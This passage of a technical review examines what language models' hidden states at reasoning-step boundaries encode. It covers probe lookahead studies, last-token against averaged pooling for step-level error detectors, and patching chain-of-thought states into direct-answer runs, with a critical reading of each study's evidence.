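Adding a multiple of $s^{\ell}$ during generation shortened the chains, and subtracting it lengthened them. Accuracy changed by only about one point for multiples up to 0.4, but the model began to repeat itself beyond about 0.8. Subtracting the GSM8K vector raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 36.4% to 38.2%, a gain of nine problems out of 500.

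Since $s^{\ell}$ separates states that precede "####" from states that precede "Step", the intervention is good evidence that boundary states influence whether the model writes another step. This supports the coming-text reading, but only for the choice between continuing and stopping. The intervention doesn't show that the model stores a step's result at the boundary.

### How far ahead can a probe see?

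Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, measured how much of the coming text can be read from states throughout the chain of thought. They trained a small network, called Tele-Lens, for each layer:

$$\tilde{h} = \mathrm{GeLU}\big((h_i^{\ell} + e_\delta)A\big)B, \qquad p = \mathrm{softmax}(\tilde{h}L)$$

The vector $e_\delta$ specifies how many tokens ahead to predict, from one to eight. The matrices $A$ and $B$ pass the state through a bottleneck of 256 numbers, GeLU is a simple non-linear function, and $L$ is the model's own fixed output matrix. The researchers applied this method to Qwen3-32B and to a version of Qwen2.5 7B they had trained on the study's 12 tasks. They expected the trained model's more regular chains to give an upper limit on planning.

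In the trained model, the correct token was among the probe's top five guesses more than half the time for the next two tokens. Accuracy fell steadily for later tokens, fastest on general-knowledge tasks such as MMLU. It stayed high for more tokens ahead on structured tasks such as Parity, in which the model goes through a list of digits and decides whether a given digit occurs an even or odd number of times. In Qwen3-32B, accuracy was much lower on every task.

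Longer foresight on Parity need not involve planning, because the chain repeats the same phrase for each digit, which makes the next line easy to predict after the first few. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found a similar contrast in models trained on artificial tasks. Before writing each token, the models encoded information mostly about the next few tokens when generating strings from a grammar, but about more distant ones when finding a path through a graph.

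The answer to a Parity problem is a better test, because it can't be predicted from the repeated phrases. The question contains all the digits, so a model could work out the answer before it starts counting. But in the trained model, the probe gave the correct answer a probability of about 0.5, no better than guessing, when three, two or one digits remained. After the last digit, the probability jumped to 0.97. Qwen3-32B showed the same jump, to 0.94. On knowledge questions, the probe could partly read the answer from the first few tokens, but it was less accurate at that point than the model was when answering without a chain of thought.

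Xu and colleagues also tried to predict the total length of the chain from its first states. This worked for Parity and for a task that involves adding numbers in a list, where the chain grows with the length of the question. It failed on most other tasks, which suggests that the models don't start with a precise outline.

If this short horizon also applies at boundaries, the state at the pen problem's line break should predict "Step" and "2" with confidence and "12 − 5" much less reliably. The 5 is only about six tokens away, but most of the tokens in between are formatting.

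### Where the next paragraph first appears

Xu and colleagues averaged over all kinds of tokens, while *ParaScopes* (Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues, 2025) examined blank lines, though in ordinary prose instead of reasoning. They copied the states at a blank line, from every layer of Llama 3.2 3B, into a prompt that contained nothing else, and let the model continue. The continuations had an average similarity of 0.43 to the real next paragraph, compared with 0.20 for unrelated text and 0.82 for a fresh attempt with the full context. A linear map trained to predict the meaning of the next paragraph did better, at 0.55. Giving the model the first five tokens of the real paragraph scored 0.50, so the blank line held about as much information about the paragraph as those five tokens did.

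They also moved the copying point token by token past the end of a paragraph, using Gemma 2 9B because it encodes a full stop and a blank line as separate tokens. Across 20 pairs of topics, similarity to the second paragraph averaged 0.12 before the blank line, 0.48 at it and 0.65 after it. In one text that moved from blockchain to Mayan architecture, similarity to the finished topic fell from around 0.5 to between 0.2 and 0.3 at the blank line.

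This is the most direct evidence on whether a boundary state describes the finished step or the next one, and the answer depends on the token. The state at the full stop still describes the finished paragraph, while the state at the blank line mostly describes the next one. In models that fuse the two into one token, a single state has to describe both paragraphs.

The experiment provides limited evidence about reasoning for two reasons. The researchers chose both topics in advance, so the model only had to move on to the second, whereas in a calculation it has to work out what comes next. The method is also biased towards information about future text, because it tests the state only by what the model writes after it is transplanted. The state could contain a fact about the finished paragraph that never appears in the continuation.

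Information at a line break may also have no effect on what a model writes next. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found that most of the models it tested, including every size of Qwen3 up to 32B and Llama 3 up to 70B, encoded information compatible with a plan at the newline. But what they wrote next depended on the last word before the newline, not on the newline.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) therefore uses a stricter definition. A state counts as planning only if it causes a particular later word and also shapes the words leading up to it, as when a representation of "accountant" makes the model write "an" instead of "a". In Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, this ability grew with size, but even the larger models seldom planned far ahead when completing rhyming couplets.

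A study of stories shows why probes that predict coming text should be compared with predictors that use only the preceding text. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the states at the ends of events in stories by four models to predict whether later events would change a character's mind, a relationship or the outside world. In all four, the probes beat the base rates for at least the next four events. But the next event was the only one for which they clearly beat predictors trained on embeddings of the preceding text. Much of the apparent foresight beyond that event may therefore be what any attentive reader could infer from the story so far.

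### Reading the operation

In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) asked whether states reflect the kind of reasoning under way. They had GPT-5 divide chains about mathematics into spans and label each with one of eight operations:

- extracting information from the question
- translating it into a formula
- breaking the problem into parts
- recalling a rule
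- deduction
- algebra
- arithmetic
- giving the final answer

On a sample of 81 spans where most human annotators agreed on a label, GPT-5 chose the same one 64 times.

For each operation, the researchers compressed the states to seven dimensions that best separated the labels, then took the direction from the average of all other spans to the average of that operation's spans. They scored each new span by how far its state pointed along that direction. The labels were most separable in the middle layers.

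A span's words and position both help identify its operation. "Therefore" often introduces a deduction, and the final answer comes last. Jeong and colleagues measured how well each clue predicts the operation. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the eight operations, using states averaged over each span.

| Model | Position only | Word counts | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.718 | 0.849 | 0.937 |
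| Gemma 4 31B | 0.751 | 0.802 | 0.899 |

In Qwen2.5 7B, the hidden states beat the word counts by only 0.041. Further checks on Qwen3-8B still favoured the hidden states, with an AUROC of 0.916 to 0.973 among spans from similar positions in the chain and 0.919 on spans that contained words typical of a different operation. The middle-layer states of common words such as "so" and "the" also varied with the surrounding operation.

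These controls are more thorough than those for step numbers, and they rule out a probe that relies only on position or single words. But word counts are a weak text baseline because they ignore word order. GPT-5 assigned the labels by reading the text, so a good enough reader could recover them without the hidden states.

The operation could be read from the first and last tokens of a span about as well as from the middle. When the researchers stopped the first token from attending to the 30 tokens before it, without changing the text, its state indicated the new operation less clearly. The model therefore uses the preceding text to identify a new operation as soon as it starts, and the states before the boundary must already contain some of the relevant information.

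A step's operation might be represented in the boundary token or in any of the other 29 tokens. Jeong and colleagues labelled each state with the operation of its own span, so their probes don't show whether the last state of one span predicts the operation of the next. Testing that last state against the labels of both spans would answer the question directly.

Probes can also detect the operation when the model makes an error. In chains with incorrect final answers, AUROC was 0.955 for spans with factual errors and 0.971 for comparable spans without them. A probe would therefore probably still detect arithmetic after "3 × 4 = 14". It would also detect arithmetic after "12 − 5 = 7", because the eight categories don't distinguish multiplication from subtraction. Some probes described earlier did distinguish such operations at the ends of steps, but they had no comparable checks for wording.

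### Training a straight path between steps

If boundary states normally held the results of their steps, forcing them into a simple pattern should harm the model's reasoning. Yuan (2026), in *Semantic Step Prediction*, ran an experiment that bears on this, although its aim was to make future states easier to predict. Yuan inserted a special token between the steps of 6,132 solutions to competition problems and fine-tuned small models on them. Let $z_k$ be the state at the special token after step $k$. As well as the usual loss for predicting the next token, the training minimised

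$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{step}} = \mathrm{mean}_k\big[1 - \cos(z_k - z_{k-1},\; z_{k+1} - z_k)\big]$$

This loss is zero when each movement points in the same direction as the one before, so it pulls the states onto a straight line. To measure the effect, Yuan predicted each state by repeating the previous movement, $\hat{z}_{k+1} = z_k + (z_k - z_{k-1})$, and divided the squared error by the squared length of the real state. The results for Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B were:

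| Training | Prediction error | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.955 | 68.8 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.600 | 73.0 |
| Straightening at random tokens | 0.226 | 66.9 |
| Straightening at step tokens | 0.006 | 73.0 |

Straightening at the step tokens reduced the error by a factor of about 100 compared with ordinary fine-tuning. The factor was 168 compared with the untrained model, but that is a poor baseline because the untrained model had presumably never seen the special token. The extrapolated state led to the same most likely next token as the real state in 93.4% of cases, though this fell to 34.1% when predicting three steps ahead.

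Accuracy was the same as with ordinary fine-tuning. This casts some doubt on the idea that the state at a boundary has to hold the step's result. If the path were perfectly straight and its steps equal, $z_2$ would equal $2z_1 - z_0$. In the pen problem, the state after "12 − 5 = 7" would then follow entirely from two states the model computed before it wrote the subtraction. It could contain the 7 only if those earlier states already determined it.

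The real paths were not perfectly straight. An error of 0.006 in squared length is about 7.5% of the state's length, which is large enough to encode a number. The states also came from the top of the network, where later tokens can't attend to them, so lower layers at the same token may have carried the result. The experiment shows that the model can work without varied states at the top of its boundary tokens, but it doesn't show that those tokens carry no content.

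A straight path also did not indicate good reasoning. Yuan used the amount of bending to detect errors in worked solutions and got an AUROC of 0.56, barely above chance. When Yuan used the same score to locate the error, it picked the right step 4.8% of the time, well below the 15% to 20% expected from guessing.

### Separating the readings in the pen problem

Suppose one chain begins "Step 1: 3 × 4 = 12." and another begins "Step 1: 4 + 4 + 4 = 12.", and both continue with "Step 2: 12 − 5 = 7." The chains share a result, a step number and a continuation, and differ only in the operation. If the boundary state mainly encodes the operation, the two states should differ clearly. Under each of the other readings, the states should be nearly the same.

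The opposite case needs two chains that share step 1 and then continue differently. The difference has to come from the question, because sampling the same prompt twice gives identical states at the boundary if step 1 is the same, whatever the model writes afterwards. In one version of the question the person gives 5 pens away, and in the other the person receives 5 more, so step 2 becomes "12 + 5 = 17". Only the coming-text reading predicts that the boundary states will differ between the two versions.

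Neither pair separates the result from the step number. Adding a step such as "Step 1: List what we know." before the multiplication would separate them, because the multiplication would then be step 2.

| Reading | Different route to 12 | Different continuation | Extra step at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | same | same | same |
| Step number | same | same | different |
| Operation | different | same | same |
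| Coming text | same | different | different only in the next number |

Any change to the text alters the states a little, so "same" can only mean more alike than a suitable control. Merin found that even an irrelevant colour word leaves a trace many tokens later. The control for the second pair could be a question in which the person "hands 5 pens to a friend", which changes the wording but not the subtraction. The states for "gives away" and "hands to a friend" should be closer to each other than either is to the state for "receives". A researcher would need many such problems with different numbers, and should compare the full stop with the line break wherever the model keeps them separate. If reasoning chains behave like the prose in Pochinkov and colleagues' experiment, the different routes to 12 should show up mainly at the full stop and the different continuations mainly at the line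 break.

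## The last token of a step compared with all its tokens

A probe needs one vector for each step, but a step of 20 tokens has 20 hidden states at every layer. Most of the experiments so far used only the last token's state, although Jeong and colleagues averaged the states of all the tokens. Researchers disagree about which works better, and part of the disagreement is about what the last token's state contains.

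### Three pooling rules

Let $h_1, \dots, h_n$ be the states of a step's $n$ tokens at one layer. The three common ways of turning them into one vector $z$ are last-token reading, a uniform average, and an average weighted towards the end:

$$z_{\text{last}} = h_n, \qquad z_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} h_j, \qquad z_{\text{end}} = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{e^{(j-1)/(n-1)}}{\sum_k e^{(k-1)/(n-1)}}\, h_j$$

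The weights in the last formula come from *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They grow exponentially, but only by a factor of $e$, or about 2.7, from the first token to the last. In a step of 20 tokens they rise from 2.9% to 7.9%, whereas a uniform average gives every token 5%. The weighted average is therefore much closer to a uniform average than to the last token.

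For a linear probe, averaging the token states and scoring the average gives the same result as scoring each token and averaging the scores. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) defines averaging the second way, which also shows how much each token contributed.

### Dilution and noise

Suppose the model writes the faulty pen step as a sentence of 20 tokens that ends "3 × 4 = 14." The mistake first appears at "14", and attention is causal, so only the states at "14" and the full stop can reflect it. If the mistake shifts both states by one unit in the same direction, the last token's state shifts by the full unit, the uniform average by $2/20 = 0.1$ units, and the weighted average by 0.15.

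A probe can undo this shrinkage by multiplying by ten, so whether averaging hurts depends on how much the states vary for unrelated reasons. If that variation has a standard deviation of 2 and is independent from token to token, averaging 20 tokens reduces it to $2/\sqrt{20} \approx 0.45$. Averaging then shrinks the signal by a factor of 10 but the noise by a factor of only 4.5, so the average is worse than the last token.

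Now suppose that the signal is present in all 20 tokens, as the type of operation might be. The average keeps the full unit and still removes most of the noise, while any one token is as noisy as before. With normally distributed noise, the AUROCs are:

| Location of the signal | Last token | Uniform average | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 2 of 20 tokens | 0.638 | 0.563 | 0.592 |
| All 20 tokens | 0.638 | 0.943 | 0.935 |

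Real tokens in one step share a topic and a question, so their noise is partly the same and averaging removes less of it. If the noise were identical in all 20 tokens, the uniform average would score 0.51 in the first case and the same as the last token in the second.

### The argument for the end of the step

*Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* argues that later tokens summarise a step and that uniform averaging gives them too little weight. It pictures each state as the previous one plus a new contribution $u_k$, which makes the average

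$$z_{\text{mean}} = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{n}\Big(1 - \frac{k-1}{n}\Big)u_k$$

where $h_0$ is what the step started with. In the pen sentence, the contribution of "14", the 19th token, has a weight of 0.1, as in the example above. But a transformer doesn't pass a running total from one position to the next. Attention selects what to bring over, and a later token may leave out much of what an earlier one contained. If the picture were accurate, the last token would have every contribution at full weight and should be the best choice of all.

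The paper's own results don't bear that out. It trained probes to detect steps that introduce incorrect or unsupported information, using questions that combine several facts and puzzles from the BIG-Bench collection. Claude labelled more than 200,000 steps, each one a sentence. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were:

| Vector used for the step | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Average weighted towards the end | 0.878 |
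| Average weighted towards improbable tokens | 0.866 |
| Highest value in each dimension | 0.862 |
| Weighted average of the five least probable tokens | 0.860 |
| Last token | 0.855 |
| Least probable token | 0.837 |
| Uniform average of the whole chain so far | 0.823 |
| Statistics of the token probabilities, without hidden states | 0.747 |

The last token did fairly well, but four rules that combine several tokens did better. The differences among these five are small, given the reported spread of 0.016 for the best score.

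The paper emphasises the gain from 0.823 to 0.878, with similar gains on two other models. But the weaker method averages every token since the chain began, so the comparison changes two things at once. In the tenth of ten equally long steps, nine tenths of that average comes from earlier steps, and leaving them out may account for most of the gain. The relevant comparison is with a uniform average of the current step alone, which the paper plots for Llama but doesn't include in its tables.

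The paper also distinguishes a judgement about one step from a judgement about the chain so far. In the faulty pen chain, only the multiplication introduces an error, but the chain stays on a wrong path unless the model corrects the 14. When scores for judgements about the chain so far were averaged over all positions, the whole-chain average did nearly as well as the paper's method (0.867 against 0.873 on Llama). This makes sense because the label and the average cover the same text. At the final step, the whole-chain average did much worse than the paper's method (0.611 against 0.727). The paper's method also gave the second probe the output of the first, so pooling does not explain all of this gap.

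### The argument for the whole step

*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion from a study of agents, which are systems that work on a task by exchanging messages and using tools. Its method, SOAP, looks for the step that introduced the error that made a run fail. An open model, which need not have written any of the steps, reads the record of the run. SOAP then averages the model's states over each step's tokens to get a vector $v$ for that step.

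SOAP doesn't learn from labelled errors. It collects such vectors from other failed runs and finds the 20 directions that account for most of their size. It then keeps a consecutive group $C$ of these directions, chosen on a small labelled validation set, and scores each step by

$$S = \frac{1}{\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}(v \cdot d_c)^2 + \epsilon}$$

where $d_c$ are the directions and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Most steps even in a failed run are ordinary, so ordinary steps should project strongly onto these directions. A weak projection gives a high score, and SOAP blames the step with the highest one. A second stage passes some of the score of later steps back to the steps they attended to.

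Replacing the average with the last token's state made the first stage less accurate in seven of eight tests and did not change its accuracy in the other. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the first stage identified the right step. DeepSeek-8B is a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's output.

| Benchmark (average steps per run) | Qwen3.5-9B, last token | Qwen3.5-9B, average | DeepSeek-8B, last token | DeepSeek-8B, average |
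|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, automatically built agents (8.7) | 29.10 | 39.15 | 29.10 | 38.62 |
| Who&When, hand-built agents (51.6) | 22.99 | 33.33 | 22.99 | 28.74 |
| TraceElephant, CaptainAgent (20.5) | 24.03 | 33.33 | 24.81 | 40.31 |
| TraceElephant, Magentic-One (29.3) | 21.01 | 21.01 | 24.64 | 29.71 |

The second stage widened the gap on the first benchmark, where the scores with Qwen were 47.62% and 29.63%. The tests are small, though. The first benchmark has 126 runs, half of them used for testing, so ten percentage points correspond to about six runs in each test set. The consistent direction of the results is therefore more convincing than the size of any one gap.

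Averaging could also help because it cancels more noise in a long step than in a short one. This tends to make the averaged vector shorter and the score higher, so SOAP might just be picking out long steps. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues found that always blaming the longest step was right only 8% to 20% of the time. When they scaled all vectors to the same length and chose the directions again, accuracy fell by 3 to 13 points in seven of the eight tests but remained above that of the length-based guesses. Vector length therefore explains some, but not most, of the method's success.

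They conclude that the state at the final token "mostly reflects what comes next", but they didn't test this by predicting the next step from that state. The conclusion fits what Pochinkov and colleagues found at blank lines in prose, although in that experiment the state at the full stop still described the finished paragraph. A single token at any position could also do badly just because it is noisy.

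A third detector, PULSE (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning*), also uses averages. It averages the states of a step separately at each layer, then measures how far the average moves and how sharply it turns from one layer to the next. A small network uses these measurements to flag factual errors, so that the system can look up the facts and rewrite the step. On medical exam questions with Qwen2.5 7B, PULSE (AUROC 0.739) did about equally well as ReProbe (0.735), a detector that reads the final token at all layers. On biology questions, which neither detector had seen in training, PULSE scored 0.727 and ReProbe 0.679. But ReProbe receives the full states, while PULSE receives only 36 numbers about their movement, so its advantage on new material may have nothing to do with averaging.

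### What could explain the disagreement

The end-weighted average still covers the whole step, so the two sides disagree less than it seems. Only Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues reported figures from a direct comparison of the last token with a uniform average over the same step, and their conditions probably put the last token at a disadvantage.

The SOAP comparison changed only the pooling rule and kept the settings, including the layer, that had been selected for averages. For the hand-built Who&When agents, that layer was the last one in both models. The last token's state at that layer is used to compute the scores for the next token, so it probably reflects what comes next more than the state at any other layer does. The sentence-level probes did best between layers 16 and 20, so a last-token version of SOAP might also do better in the middle of the network.

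The last token is also at a disadvantage in the lowest layers. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, trained probes to tell whether the earlier steps of an arithmetic problem contained a planted error. At the embedding layer, probes on the last token scored exactly 0.5 in all five models, as they must if every prompt ends in the same token. An average of the embeddings includes the altered number, so it can carry information before the model has computed anything. In *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, the weighted average already reached 0.827 at layer 2 of Llama, compared with 0.880 at layer 16. Much of the information in an averaged state may therefore be about which words the step contains, which a text baseline would also have.

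The scoring method also matters. A supervised probe can learn from labels to use a faint direction in the last token's state, whereas SOAP uses only the directions that dominate the vectors. If information about the upcoming token dominates the last token's state, SOAP could miss an error that a supervised probe could detect there.

The studies also define a step differently: one uses single sentences and the other uses whole agent messages. Averaging did better on the longer steps, which suggests that dilution isn't the main problem and that the signal is spread through the message. If only two tokens in a 300-token message carried the signal, averaging would shrink it to 1/150 of its strength. A spread-out signal is plausible for a bad decision, since an agent that has chosen the wrong approach may describe and carry it out throughout the message. An arithmetic slip may be confined to one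 number.

The choice between reading the last token and averaging over all tokens also depends on whether the property concerns what the model has already written or what it is about to write. Jeong and colleagues could read a span's operation about equally well at its beginning, middle and end, which favours averaging. *ReLope* (2026) predicted whether a model that reads both images and text was about to answer correctly, and the last token was the best single position to read. This is expected, because the model produces its answer from that position.

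### Comparing the rules on the same traces

Goel and colleagues compared the last token with the average over all tokens on identical arithmetic chains. At the best layers, the two differed by at most 0.005 in AUROC, and neither was consistently better. But every score was at least 0.98, which leaves little room for a difference, and the average covered the whole prompt instead of one step.

*PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) tested 19 pooling rules on ordinary passages, mostly 300 to 500 tokens long, using 17 properties such as academic tone and sentiment. Across three models, the uniform average of all tokens scored 0.770 and the last token scored 0.764. The average did better in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, but the last token did better in Llama 3.1 8B (0.777 against 0.767). Which method scores higher can therefore depend on the model, even with the same texts and labels.

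Settling the question for reasoning steps would require applying both rules to the same steps, with the same labels and model, on both agent runs and sentence-by-sentence reasoning. Each rule would need its own choice of layer and its own probe. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), a direction fitted at the last token did worse in every case when the researchers applied it to all tokens and kept the highest score. Researchers would also need to check numerical precision. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) corrected an average-pooling result that was near chance only because a 16-bit number format had rounded away the differences between classes.

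Each step should have two labels, one for whether it contains an error and one for what the next step does. If the last token mostly reflects what comes next, it should predict the second label better than the average of all the step's tokens does, and the first label worse. A randomly chosen token from the middle of the step would serve as a control. If it detects errors as poorly as the last token does, the weakness comes from reading only one token. If it does better, the last token lacks information about errors that the rest of the step still contains. The researcher should also group the results by step length, and test the full stop and the line break separately wherever they are separate tokens.

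## Whether the model uses what its step states contain

The model may not use the value 12 even if a probe can decode it from the state at the end of step 1. Patching can test whether it does. The largest patching experiments on written reasoning copy single states from a chain of thought into a run where the model must answer immediately.

### Moving a state into a direct answer

*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K. For each problem, the researchers prompted the model to reason step by step and stored the states of every token in its chain. They then prompted it to give only the final number, and replaced the state of this prompt's last token, just before the answer, with one state from the chain at the same layer. In the pen problem, one such patch would use the state at the equals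 sign of step 1, and it would succeed if the last number in the output were 7.

The researchers tried every token of the chain at every second layer, which comes to nearly 3,000 patches per problem for Llama.

| | Llama 3.1 8B (%) | Qwen 2.5 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with a chain of thought | 84.6 | 89.2 |
| Accuracy when answering at once | 8.7 | 19.8 |
| Problems that at least one patch solved | 99.5 | 99.7 |

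Llama wrote 211 chains with wrong answers, and in all but six, patching at least one state from the chain also produced the right answer. On average, 12.6% of patches from wrong chains succeeded, a lower share than for correct chains. When one correct chain and one wrong chain were picked at random, the correct chain had the higher share of successful patches 82% of the time.

The next table gives success rates for some of the twelve kinds of token. Each rate is the share of a problem's patches that succeeded, averaged over problems.

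| Source of the state | Llama 3.1 8B (%) | Qwen 2.5 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Verb | 41.8 | 47.4 |
| Person or thing in the problem | 36.1 | 39.6 |
| Equals sign | 17.2 | 20.3 |
| Result of a calculation | 19.2 | 11.9 |
| Number being calculated with | 13.2 | 11.5 |
| Punctuation | 16.1 | 22.0 |
| Step marker | 13.4 | 18.4 |
| Any token in the first quarter of the chain | 33.6 | 36.0 |
| Any token in the last quarter | 22.0 | 23.2 |

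In ordinary text, commas and full stops can carry much of a passage's sentiment, but in these chains punctuation was a poor source. The paper ranks it last, although in its own figures step markers and operands did worse in Llama, and punctuation came fourth of twelve in Qwen. Even so, Qwen's 22.0% accuracy with the punctuation patch is barely above the 19.8% it gets with no patch.

Patching the state at a result into Qwen made a correct answer less likely than leaving the model unpatched, even though that state certainly contains the result. The state at "12", for example, contains the 12 because its embedding does. Success in this experiment therefore does not measure whether a state holds an intermediate value.

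### Counting successes among thousands of patches

The figure of more than 99% counts a problem as solved if any one of its patches works. If each of 3,000 patches had an independent chance of one in a thousand, the expected share of solved problems would be

$$1 - 0.999^{3000} \approx 0.95$$

Real patches are not independent, but the paper's figures show the same inflation. The researchers sorted Llama's outputs by type, including one that consisted mostly of stray symbols and repetition. Only 3.0% of the outputs of this type ended in the right answer, yet 29.2% of problems had at least one correct output of this type. The success rates for each kind of token also count failures, so they don't have this weakness.

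Perhaps any disturbance at the last position can make the model change its answer, sometimes to the right one. To test this, the researchers took about 65,000 successful patches from 100 problems in Llama and replaced each state $h$ with a noisier one of the same length:

$$\tilde h = \|h\|\left(\alpha\,\hat h + \sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\;\hat u\right)$$

Here $\hat h$ is the original direction, $\hat u$ is a random direction at right angles to it, and $\alpha$ is the cosine similarity between the old state and the new one.

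| Similarity to the original state | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches that still succeed (%) | 100.0 | 82.5 | 67.0 | 33.3 | 20.7 |

The steady decline is good evidence that the direction of the state matters. A fully random vector still worked for 20.7% of the patches, so roughly a fifth of the successes may not depend on anything specific to the chain.

However, the researchers ran the control only on patches that had already succeeded, because noise might turn some failures into successes by chance. The control therefore doesn't show how often random vectors would turn failures into successes, which is needed to judge the headline figure. With the same 3,000 attempts per problem, random vectors might solve a large share of the problems.

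### Carrying the solution or starting the reasoning

During a patched run, the whole question is still in the prompt, and the layers above the patch can attend to it. A state from a chain of thought might therefore trigger written reasoning without itself containing the solution, which the model would then work out in the new text.

Llama's outputs after patching support this objection.

| What the model wrote after the patch | Share of outputs, first quarter (%) | Share of outputs, last quarter (%) | Success rate overall (%) |
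|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning in words | 21.9 | 9.8 | 62.5 |
| Mostly equations | 19.5 | 15.3 | 51.8 |
| One shortened step | 8.6 | 5.9 | 36.6 |
| Only an answer | 32.9 | 48.6 | 10.8 |

When the patched model gave only an answer, it was right 10.8% of the time, barely more than the 8.7% it achieves without a patch. The patch helped mostly when the model wrote new reasoning. With states from the last quarter of the chain, 15.3% of the answers given without reasoning were correct. This is modest evidence that late states carry something close to the answer, which is plausible because the model has usually worked it out by then.

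The success of early states is also easier to explain by triggering. The researchers searched for the one layer and relative position in the chain that worked best across all problems. Patching at a location in the first quarter solved 71% and 80% of the problems under the two more generous limits on output length, while no location in the later quarters solved more than 24%. This test partly answers the complaint about counting because it uses only one patch per problem. But the model has written little of the calculation so early in the chain, and the experiments with short equations found few signs of finished results before the chain reaches them. An accuracy of 80% is also close to what Llama achieves when it reasons from the start.

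In one of the paper's examples, George has 200 bananas and 45% more pears than bananas. Llama's original chain wrongly calculated the number of pears as 0.145 × 200 = 29. The researchers took a layer-13 state from the word "find" in that chain. The patched model wrote that it needed to find the number of pears, calculated 0.45 × 200 = 90, and reached the correct total of 490. The new text contains all the arithmetic that corrected the mistake. In other examples, the successful state came from layer 1 or layer 3, where attention can have done very little to work out a solution.

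This may also explain why verbs did so well. The patched model often continued as if it had just written the source word, and a verb such as "find" needs more words to complete the sentence. A number can stand alone as an answer, and states from numbers led to bare answers in 69% to 81% of cases. The researchers reply that numbers did worse than verbs even when the model went on to reason in full, so the states must also differ in the information they hold. That is a fair point, but reasoning that starts from a stray number may do worse just because of that start.

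*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* therefore has a stronger title than its evidence supports. The same model can restart from many states in a failed chain and succeed, even if few of those states contain the solution.

Patching between two different problems would distinguish the explanations. Suppose the source chain is about 5 boxes of 4 pens, with 5 pens given away, so its values are 20 and 15. The direct run asks the same about 3 boxes, so its answer is 7. If the patched model answers 15, the state carried the solution, but if it reasons its way to 7, the state only started the reasoning. In the published experiments, both runs use the same question, so either mechanism leads to the right answer.

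### A separate direction for each question

Mehrafarin and Konstas came closer to testing the objection in November 2026. They reused the patch outcomes with which they had labelled states for their probes. For each question, they averaged the states that had led to the right answer, $c^+$, and the states from the same chain that had not, $c^-$. They combined the two averages into a "task-solving direction":

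$$d \propto c^+ - 0.5\,c^-$$

They then ran the direct prompt again and rotated the state at its last token to point along $d$, without changing its length. They did this once, at one late layer, before the model wrote anything. The table gives averages over 25 tasks.

| | Llama accuracy (%) | Llama tokens | Qwen accuracy (%) | Qwen tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 46 | 1 | 52 | 1 |
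| Chain of thought | 69 | 197 | 77 | 245 |
| The question's own direction | 85 | 19 | 86 | 19 |
| Average of its failed states | 9 | 4 | 16 | 6 |
| Average direction for the task | 46 | 8 | 50 | 15 |

Using one average direction for every question in a task gave no improvement on average. If the states only switched the model from answering to reasoning, that direction should have worked for every question, so the result is evidence that they do more than that.

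The average direction helped by more than ten points on only two tasks, the two that most require written calculation. On GSM8K, it raised Llama's accuracy from 9% to 32%, while the question's own direction raised it to 86%. On a set of long arithmetic expressions, the average direction raised accuracy from 0% to 48%, and the question's own direction raised it to 82%. A general push towards calculating therefore accounts for about 30% of the gain on GSM8K and more than half of the gain on the expressions, and the rest depends on something specific to the question.

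Part of what the direction contains may come from the labels. Mehrafarin and Konstas needed the correct answers to decide which states belonged in $c^+$. For a yes-or-no question, sorting states by whether they lead to the right answer also sorts them by whether they favour "yes" or "no", so the direction can contain the answer before the model does any reasoning. That would explain Llama's perfect score on true-or-false expressions with an average of 3 tokens. When the researchers rotated the state towards the average of the failed states, Llama scored between 5% and 11% on five of the six tasks with two possible answers. This is consistent with a push towards the wrong answer, although outputs with no readable answer also counted as wrong.

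The results for word problems are harder to dismiss, because the answer can be any number. In one GSM8K question, Ali has $21 and receives half of Leila's $100. Llama's direct answer was 121. With the question's direction, it wrote "add $21 and $50" and reached 71 without writing the division. In the pen problem, the equivalent output would begin "12 − 5". The direction may have supplied the 50, or the model may have halved 100 internally after starting the right calculation.

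Two further tests suggest that the direction mainly helps the model start well. When the researchers applied the full rotation at every generated token, with $c^+$ alone as the target, accuracy fell to 6% in both models, so the models seem to need their ordinary states for the calculation itself. The researchers also trained a regressor to predict the direction from the direct prompt, but using its predictions did not change accuracy. So far, nobody can find a new question's direction without first generating its chain and checking the patches against the right answer.

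### Predicting which steps the answer depends on

Moving a state into another run shows what the model can do with it there. Other studies use the original chain, measure which steps the answer depends on, and test whether hidden states predict which steps those are.

One way to measure a step's importance is by resampling. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) estimates the model's chance of reaching its original answer when it continues from different points in the chain. If $V_k$ is the chance after step $k$, the importance of that step is

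$$A_k = V_k - V_{k-1}$$

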